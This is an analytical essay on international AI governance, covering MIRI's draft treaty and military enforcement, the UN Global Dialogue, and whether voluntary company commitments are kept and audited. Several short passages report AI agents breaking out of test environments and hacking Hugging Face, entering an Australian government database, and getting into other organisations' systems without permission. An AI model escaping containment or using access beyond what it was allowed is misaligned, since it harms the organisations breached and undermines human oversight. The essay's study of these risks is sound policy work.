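All these plans otherwise depend on national authorities, which may not apply the penalties equally. *A Narrow Path* calls for regulators with adequate independence from politics, which is difficult to achieve in China's one-party system. Local officials also do not always carry out Beijing's orders. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. Officials might similarly protect an AI company that brought their region investment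 and prestige.

Technical competence and outside checks may make up for some of Chinese regulators' lack of independence. Pollution enforcement in China improved when the central government sent its own inspectors and bypassed local authorities. China's civil nuclear regulators answer to Party-led ministries, yet they work with international inspectors and have a good record by most accounts. Political change can weaken enforcement in the United States too, where the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order ended with the change of president.

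MIRI's draft makes each government responsible for preventing violations on its territory, so a lenient regulator could put the whole country in breach. If that country were the United States or China, the other would then face the Council's veto.

### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a deterrence plan with no agreement or council behind it. They want governments to make clear in advance the steps from covert interference to bombing, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

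Deterrence relies on much the same weapons as MIRI's Article XII, but MIRI's agreement adds a published limit on training, a way to ask questions before attacking, and terms for stopping. Under deterrence alone, each government decides for itself what counts as an intolerable bid for dominance. It might see a rival double the size of a data centre and have no reliable way to learn whether the rival was serving more customers or training a dangerous system.

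Deterrence doesn't require a signed agreement, so it could work to some extent between governments that reject international control of AI. However, it does little to reassure a government that would hold back if it knew its rival was holding back too. It also fails if the rival can hide its project or finish before anyone understands what it is doing. MIRI's agreement has some of the same weakness, but its inspections and chip declarations should make a secret project harder to run.

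*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic that a treaty could work without military enforcement. It argues that once political leaders generally understood how dangerous a race to superintelligence was, their fear of conflict might be "enforcement enough." That argument holds if governments are rational and each would rather stop as long as the other does. Scher and colleagues want the threat of force for governments that misjudge the danger.

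### Would an attack be legal?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits countries from threatening or using force against each other. The Charter has two exceptions: the Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's Article XII relies on self-defence, on the grounds that threats from superintelligence could be so large and fast that countries might have to act pre-emptively.

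Self-defence is a weak legal basis for bombing an illegal training run. Some lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test, from a nineteenth-century dispute between the United States and Britain, requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no time to deliberate. An illegal training run is not an armed attack, and its developers may not intend one. Bombing it would be closer to preventive war, which means attacking now to remove a danger that might appear later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor on such grounds in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned it.

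The attack might instead target a company in a country that could not or would not stop the company's training run. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) discusses a controversial doctrine that permits force on another country's territory in roughly this situation. But the doctrine applies when an armed group has already attacked, so it would not cover a company that was only training a model.

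Supporters of Article XII can reply that the Charter's drafters had armies in mind, and that a country cannot wait for the first blow if it might kill everyone. That may be a good argument for changing the law, but it does not show that the law already permits such attacks. Governments could also use a rule that lets them bomb research they fear to justify attacks unrelated to AI.

Members might also argue that they all consented to Protective Actions when they joined. Lawyers disagree about how far a country can consent in advance to force against itself, and a country might withdraw its consent just before an attack. The UN Charter also overrides conflicting obligations in other agreements. The argument is even weaker against countries outside the treaty, because a treaty cannot bind a country that has not accepted it. Article XII therefore has the least legal support against countries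 that never joined or have left, which are among its most likely targets.

Security Council authorisation would provide a firmer basis, because the Council can act against a threat to peace before any armed attack. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. This route might work against a smaller country whose project worried all five, but not against any of the five.

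Governments sometimes use force without good legal grounds. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* says the illegality of the American operation against Iran is "not in dispute", yet the United States went ahead. Legality would still matter to an AI coalition, because it would need other countries to join its sanctions and accept that an attack on a data centre was not the start of a wider war.

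### Escalation and pretexts

An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a country with nuclear weapons. To prevent retaliation, MIRI's draft would have members promise in advance not to treat a justified Protective Action as a provocation. But the country under attack might well deny that the action was justified, and a government that had already broken the agreement on training might not keep this promise either.

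Supporters of military enforcement accept that it is dangerous. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that military force may be necessary if a country is determined to continue, but calls this "not ideal". Supporters argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people restraint was meant to protect. A leader who is sure of that might risk a war, but one who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe from a rival's project and a 20% chance of nuclear war from bombing it has much less reason to attack.

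The rival can make the same estimate and may decide that the threat is a bluff. Threats of force are therefore more credible against weaker countries than between the United States and China. Cyber sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it may also achieve less. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an attack that interrupts training could set them back only a few days.

Governments might also use an AI violation as an excuse for an attack they wanted to make anyway. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. MIRI's draft forbids regime change and requires the attacker to name its targets, which would make some abuses more obvious. But the attacker decides whether its evidence is credible, and the draft sets no standard of proof.

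The November 2025 draft also provides for weaker review after a Protective Action than an earlier version did. Article XII of the earlier version, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required the Executive Council to report on each Protective Action to a conference of all member countries. The November 2025 draft omits that report. A smaller country that considered an American strike unjustified could still complain under Article XI, but the United States would sit on the Council hearing the complaint and could probably block a finding against itself under the consensus rule.

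## Why do others prefer dialogue and voluntary commitments?

Dialogue advocates doubt the great powers would sign an agreement like MIRI's, and think its limits might be out of date before it took effect. They would start with what governments will accept now, such as regular talks, a shared body of evidence and public promises. Many expect some binding rules to follow. The current US government makes several of the same arguments but does not want binding international rules at any stage.

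### The UN's Global Dialogue

The largest trial of this approach is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, to carry out a promise in the previous year's Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on technology. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, every member state can take part. Once a year, governments meet companies, academics and civil-society groups to compare practices and look for common approaches. The Dialogue cannot make rules and covers only civilian AI.

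Before the first session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means help with the computing power, skills and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The governments' choice is understandable, because a country with no AI companies and few AI chips can do little about a dangerous training run in California, but it can train its own regulators if somebody helps to pay.

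The session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* (2026) reports that the UN counted delegations from 163 countries, and that Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of those countries had never joined a debate on AI before. Guterres told the delegates that red lines should be one of four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. Civil-society groups wanted the co-chairs to include specific prohibitions in their summary. CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists, among others, bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that adds to the threat from biological weapons.

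The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging: countries should weigh AI's promise against its risks; they need investment to close gaps in computing power and skills; they must consider human rights, above all the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four concerns binding limits, red lines or verification.

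The co-chairs also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

The second session will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have the harder task of getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. These understandings would still not be legally binding.

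The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at the same time. The UN selected its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they do not represent governments or companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The panel reviews the evidence and presents its findings at each Dialogue, but it does not tell governments which policies to adopt and cannot inspect laboratories.

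The panel published a preliminary report shortly before the Geneva session and has since added shorter briefs. According to the Center on International Cooperation, one brief covered a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Without such a brief, a government that has no AI specialists of its own would have to rely on press reports or on the company.

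### Who gets a say

Many of the countries that pushed for the UN Dialogue value it mainly for its legitimacy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*. The UN is the only forum where every country can help shape the rules. Countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, although other countries also live with the consequences.

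A long consultation could also improve enforcement later if it makes governments more willing to help. MIRI's draft gives most countries no seat on its Executive Council, but depends on them to declare their chips, admit inspectors and join sanctions. Governments that had no part in setting the limits may suspect that the limits are meant to keep them behind, and cooperate as little as they can.

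Enforcement advocates answer that most countries could not build superintelligence if they tried, so an agreement among the United States, China and the few countries that make advanced chips would cover most of the danger. Without the United States and China, even an agreement among all other countries would cover very little of it. A universal forum also has to satisfy its most reluctant members. Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), supports the Dialogue but accepts that the inclusiveness that gives it legitimacy also makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator.

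Governments' statements in Geneva support this criticism. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compared the statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Many participants called for some coordination, but the statements contained very little about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a threat to peace. The scholars thought access to the technology was the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Such commitments would be an achievement for the countries that asked for access, but they would not limit training runs.

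Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted that getting 193 states to agree is "almost impossible". She proposed letting willing countries go first, particularly on protecting children. Enforcement advocates could say the same about a treaty. If a group of countries may act on child safety before everyone agrees, it is hard to see why another group should have to wait for all 193 before limiting AI training.

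### Rules for a moving target

Advocates of soft rules also think nobody yet knows enough to write good law, and a treaty may lock in today's mistakes for decades. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a working paper from the UN's university, concludes that a UN body should concentrate on norms and consensus because the UN has little capacity for technical oversight.

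Compute thresholds show how quickly a rule can become outdated. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, which is close to an estimate that the research group Epoch AI published in 2024. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only about 4 × 10²² in five years, because 3⁵ is 243. A treaty that kept its original limit of 10²⁵ would then allow more than 200 times the compute needed to build that model. Five years is a short time in treaty-making. The Council of Europe took about two years to negotiate its AI convention, which is still not in force.

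Sixteen companies from several countries signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, only six months after the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Cameron Kerry, a former US official at the Brookings Institution, likes this approach. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly* (Kerry, 2024), he argued that networks of governments, companies and researchers had already produced unprecedented cooperation on AI. He wrote that the UN should use the agility of these networks rather than build a superstructure on top of them, and should concentrate on access and capacity-building.

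The most practical recent plan of this kind comes from Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister. They led the Geneva discussions on safe and trustworthy AI. In September 2026 Finlay, in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, an article with Bogantes Zamora, proposed steps that the UN could take at once:

- give the scientific panel a formal channel into the Dialogue's negotiations before May 2027;
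- assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the OECD principles, the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and the technical standards that engineers already use;
- create a trust fund so that poorer countries and groups can attend, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel;
- let a few countries run joint "sandboxes", in which regulators try out rules together across borders.

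Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also propose a stricter measure: developers should release a new AI system only after independent testers have checked it against agreed thresholds. This is much of what enforcement advocates want, but the plan includes no response to a developer that releases a system that failed the tests, or to a government that allows it.

Enforcement advocates draw the opposite conclusion from the same scientific uncertainty. They argue that if nobody can say whether the next model will be dangerous, it should not be built yet. The scientific panel itself warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. Advocates consider waiting for settled science a poor policy for a technology that might cause an irreversible disaster, though it would suit one whose harms arrive gradually.

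The worry about outdated law is easier to fix, because negotiators can put numerical thresholds in an annex that members update without reopening the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals in such an annex. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks to the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. Although that is fast for a treaty, an AI agreement would need a quicker procedure, perhaps one that lets a technical body lower a threshold at once and governments object afterwards. Either procedure requires governments to trust somebody to make the changes.

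### Can soft rules harden?

Many advocates of dialogue see talks as a first stage. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommends a "roadmap" that would gather scattered initiatives into a single framework with annexes for governments to negotiate. Governments could agree on the general framework early and add firmer commitments as they became ready.

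Some voluntary rules on AI have already become binding. The Council of Europe convention takes its definition of an AI system almost word for word from the OECD's voluntary principles. Companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and in 2025 California required the largest developers to publish one. The companies had already written such frameworks, which helped legislators see that the requirement was feasible.

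Enforcement advocates can point out that California could turn a promise into law because it already had a legislature, courts and power over the companies. No comparable authority exists over countries. Turning promises into law can also be very slow. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two treaties that turned most of it into binding law did not enter into force until 1976. Some promises never become law. A weak commitment can relieve the pressure for a stronger one, because governments can say that they have dealt with the problem.

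Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) offers some support for the cautious approach. It describes the panel and Dialogue as designed to survive a race between the great powers, but lists a lack of enforceability among their main weaknesses, along with scarce funding and US-China rivalry.

PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues for direct oversight of AI laboratories, like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. In 1953 an arrangement between Washington and Moscow looked politically impossible, but the agency was operating four years later, so the great powers' current refusal may not last. However, the example also supports the case for dialogue, because the early agency had modest powers and its inspectors have never been responsible for limiting the American or Soviet arsenals.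 Inspectors at the leading American and Chinese AI laboratories would need to go further than that.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Critics of consensus forums can point to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each strike. In November 2013, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms, agreed to discuss these weapons. The most impressive AI systems at the time could label photographs. The members adopted 11 non-binding principles in 2019 and continued the talks.

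In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that supported continued work on autonomous weapons, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus voting against. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. But members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

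On 21 November 2026, countries finally agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the rules will be binding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, an article in The Science Diplomat, reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Two days after the decision, Guterres repeated the demand for a ban at an AI safety summit in Barbados.

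Enforcement advocates blame this delay on talks that have no deadline and give every participant a veto. A dialogue advocate could answer that the demand for binding law held up the talks, and that voluntary rules might have come sooner. That answer has some merit, since the 2019 principles took far less time than the decision to draft rules. But a government that opposes any restriction can veto a voluntary text as easily as a binding one, so the delay is a stronger argument against requiring consensus than against dialogue or treaties.

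Governments can also negotiate elsewhere when a forum is deadlocked. After talks under the same convention failed to produce a landmine ban in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. The ban could still do a lot of good without them because many other countries had laid mines. But a limit on frontier AI that left out the United States and China would not cover most of the developers it was meant to restrict.

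Talks between only two governments avoid the problem of 193 vetoes. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, through such talks, Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, meant to keep an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating such talks as arms control. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted them to produce modest limits on both countries' AI, but the Brookings article objects that this would turn a discussion about reducing risks into a negotiation over mutual commitments.

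Two governments can warn each other about a rogue AI agent without agreeing on how powerful either side's models may become, which makes the warning channel easier to accept. But the channel was not yet working in mid-November, and officials still relied mostly on direct contact with their counterparts, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

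### Sovereignty and power

Enforcement involves foreigners inspecting a country's most valuable companies and perhaps its military secrets, and the United States objects to this on principle. At the Security Council in September 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf and told other governments, "You should do the same for your people" (News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026)). The administration gave other reasons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which associated many international efforts with burdensome regulation, cultural agendas contrary to American values and growing Chinese influence (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*).

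The US position had not softened by November 19, when President Trump spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders before meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* (2026).

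China's official position leaves more room for international rules but mostly seeks cooperation rather than enforcement. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In the summer of 2026, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with more laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. China could take all of these measures without admitting foreign inspectors. At the Security Council, its ambassador Fu Cong accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly, and called for open-source technology and wider cooperation, as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'* (2026) reports.

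Fu's charge of monopoly was apparently aimed at American policy, but it also fits many enforcement plans. These plans rely on controlling advanced chips, and the United States and its allies dominate the supply chain. The plans could preserve the current ranking of countries in AI, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear weapons when it recognised five nuclear powers and asked all other countries to forgo the bomb. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, who hosted the November summit, wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

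Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised the concerns about liberty and concentrated power in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that trying to keep powerful AI in few hands would require increasingly intrusive surveillance as the technology got cheaper, and would leave society dependent on a small number of companies. MIRI's draft lends some support to the concern about liberty. It restricts research as well as hardware, so governments would have to investigate what scientists were working on and publishing, and an authoritarian government might welcome the excuse to do so.

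Enforcement advocates have a better reply on sovereignty than on research. On the day Kratsios told each country to regulate for itself, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia can regulate AI at home, but the agent was not built there. Mottley has suggested that AI companies should pay when their agents cause damage in Barbados, and that a kill switch should be a condition of buying their products. Barbados is too small a market to dictate terms to a large AI company, so a common rule would protect it better.

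Supporters of a treaty can also say that an unrestrained race would entrench the leading powers more than a treaty would, because the winner might not need anyone's consent again. Limits on training would fall hardest on the countries in front. Their fairness would depend on details such as who sits on the council and who gets to use the permitted systems. On privacy, inspectors can count chips in large data centres without reading anyone's messages. Policing research is much more intrusive. An agreement that left it out would be easier to defend, but its compute limits would need tightening more often as algorithms improved.

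### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan do not rely on diplomacy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani argued that AI is transformative and its abilities will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urged governments to reform their institutions.

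Resilience means making society harder to damage and quicker to recover, whoever has the dangerous model. Software companies can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Firms that make DNA to order can screen for sequences from dangerous viruses. A country can begin this work without a treaty, a rival's permission or knowledge of what is happening inside a foreign data centre. The money is not wasted if forecasts about superintelligence turn out to be wrong. These measures would also help if a limit on training had already failed because somebody had stolen a model or trained one in secret.

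This argument is strong when applied to attacks that a society can survive and learn from, but much weaker for the danger that worries MIRI, because nobody can recover from human extinction and improve the defences. The three authors' view that organisations change slowly also creates a difficulty for their argument. If hospitals and power companies take years to adopt useful AI, they may take as long to protect themselves against harmful AI, while a small group of criminals can start using a new model the day it comes out. Limits on the most capable models could give the defenders more time.

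## Have voluntary AI commitments been kept, and who checks?

AI companies have generally kept the promises that required little of them, such as describing what their models can do. The leading companies have since weakened the most demanding promise, to stop development if it became too dangerous. Outsiders cannot check many of the promises in between, such as those on security.

Most of the evidence concerns three sets of commitments. Companies made one to the White House in 2023 and signed another, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in Seoul in May 2024. The third is a code of conduct for AI developers, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. No regulator enforces any of these, so anyone who wants to check whether companies have kept them usually has to rely on what the companies publish.

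| Method of checking | Who sees the evidence | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A company publishes a safety framework, its plan for managing severe risks | Everyone sees the plan, but only the company sees whether it follows it | Bad publicity, or a fine where a law such as California's applies |
| A company answers the Hiroshima questionnaire | Everyone sees the answers | Nothing |
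| A government institute tests a model | The institute and the company; the public sees what they release | The institute can warn the company, but stopping it takes a separate legal power |
| An outside auditor reviews the company | The auditor and the company, and sometimes readers of a summary | The company decides what to fix |
| Researchers or campaigners publish a scorecard | Everyone, though the scorers work mainly from public documents | A low grade and some press coverage |

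### The 2023 White House commitments

Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled their disagreements, which affected about a quarter of the 480 scores.

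The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

A company got a point only if the researchers found enough public evidence. A zero could therefore mean that the company broke its promise, kept it without telling anyone, or described its work somewhere the researchers did not look. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

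Secrecy is a particularly plausible explanation for the worst result, on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model, and a company that described its defences in detail might help one. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%, though some signatories hardly develop models at all. (The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies average 17%, which matches its abstract.) Still, for each security criterion, public documents showed that at least one company met it, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

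The scores can also make companies look better than they are. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned credit for reporting their models' capabilities, which also helps them promote those models.

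Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments changed the companies' behavior, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments were a better fit with its existing business practices.

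### The Seoul commitments

Part of the Seoul promise is much easier to check, because the companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks, and a private framework does not meet that commitment. The companies also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies it names.

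By mid-2026 at least two signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, still had not published their frameworks. Mistral has signed a European code that requires it to give regulators a framework, so they may have seen one that the public has not.

The 12 companies that published frameworks kept that part of the promise, but many of the frameworks commit them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The paper discloses that most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

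Stelling and colleagues graded the texts of the companies' frameworks, not the companies' conduct, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. No AI company has met the standard they used, and a framework that combined the best current answer to every criterion would still score only 54%. For checking compliance, their most useful finding is that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a framework forbids "severe" risk without defining it, outsiders cannot show that the company has exceeded that limit.

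They do report one apparent breach. Elon Musk's company xAI had committed to sharing the results of its safety evaluations, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Grok 4 also scored above the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published the following month, omitted those thresholds and replaced "would" with "may" in several places.

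### The promise to stop

The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The grades have the same weakness as the White House scores. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for such a ban. This indicator should have had little effect on the overall grades, since it is one of ten in one of six categories.

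The changes to companies' written policies are firmer evidence, because anyone can compare the old and new versions. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced some of its commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not promise to follow alone. Google DeepMind's framework now lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

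These companies changed their promises rather than outright breaking them, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Because the promises were public, outsiders could see the retreat, which defenders of voluntary commitments can fairly cite in their favor. But competitors have little reason to hold back if a company can rewrite its own limit when it becomes inconvenient.

The companies now sound much like enforcement advocates on verification. According to the Future of Life Institute, in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify.

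### Questionnaires, government tests and auditors

The G7 asked the OECD to monitor how companies apply the Hiroshima code. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risks, which originally had 39 questions. The OECD publishes the answers but "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them, and taking part does not certify that an organisation follows the code.

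By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports from the first round and 35 from the second. The reporting organizations range from Microsoft and OpenAI to a South Korean preparatory school. None of the reports come from China, so Western governments cannot learn anything about Chinese developers from the scheme.

In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 reports and surveyed 110 people who work on AI. They found that filling in the questionnaire helped companies organise their safety work and find gaps in it. But most answers were too general to verify, and few distinguished what a company already did from what it planned to do. Companies rarely gave numbers, such as error rates, that would show whether their safeguards worked. Bogen and colleagues want each report to identify any independently audited parts and give the auditor's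 name, the date and the findings.

Government testers can see more than people who read answers to a questionnaire. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the American institute's successor early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

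The public has since learned less about the tests. In August 2026 the leading American companies agreed to a new voluntary framework for government reviews, but the administration did not publish it (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). A month later a group of advocacy organisations asked President Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers, and developers might train their models to pass it. But unless the government publishes at least the rules, outsiders cannot tell what a company has to do to pass.

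An article in Just Security identifies a more basic problem, that a voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". The American government used the law when it wanted to stop a model. In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension under export-control rules.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Outside auditors could check this, and Anthropic and G42 have both promised such reviews. Anthropic's would be roughly annual and cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that the company had written a required risk report without judging whether its conclusions were right.

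The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Businesses choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits, and regulators can punish negligent auditors. A voluntary audit can still uncover problems that managers have missed, and it is most useful to a company that wants to find them.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest American commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, gives auditors a central role. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Its title is misleading because the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

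Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of protection. A company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outsider should then assess it too, and a committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed. The accord specifically says that models should not hack into systems. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

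In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, compares the accord with the agreements CFIUS negotiates with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official points to the accord's central sentence, in which the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. A company could ignore all four without making that sentence false. CFIUS would insist on "will" or "shall", but the accord uses "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and establish standards.

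That reading is a little harsh, because the accord also says that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to the extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This is a promise, but it has no date or legal force, though Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The accord still fails most of the CFIUS test. The outside assessment could make it partly verifiable, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, so the government cannot rely on seeing them, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. It is harder to say whether the accord will be effective, but companies still have the same commercial reasons to push ahead.

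Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the administration met the companies again on 3 December and set some dates. (The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI; Musk runs both.) By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

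These dates are an improvement. On 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal would be informative. But the auditors are to start work a month before the minimum standards they might check against are due. In the statement as Reuters reports it, the White House also does not say whether anyone outside the companies will read the audits or what will happen if one finds problems.

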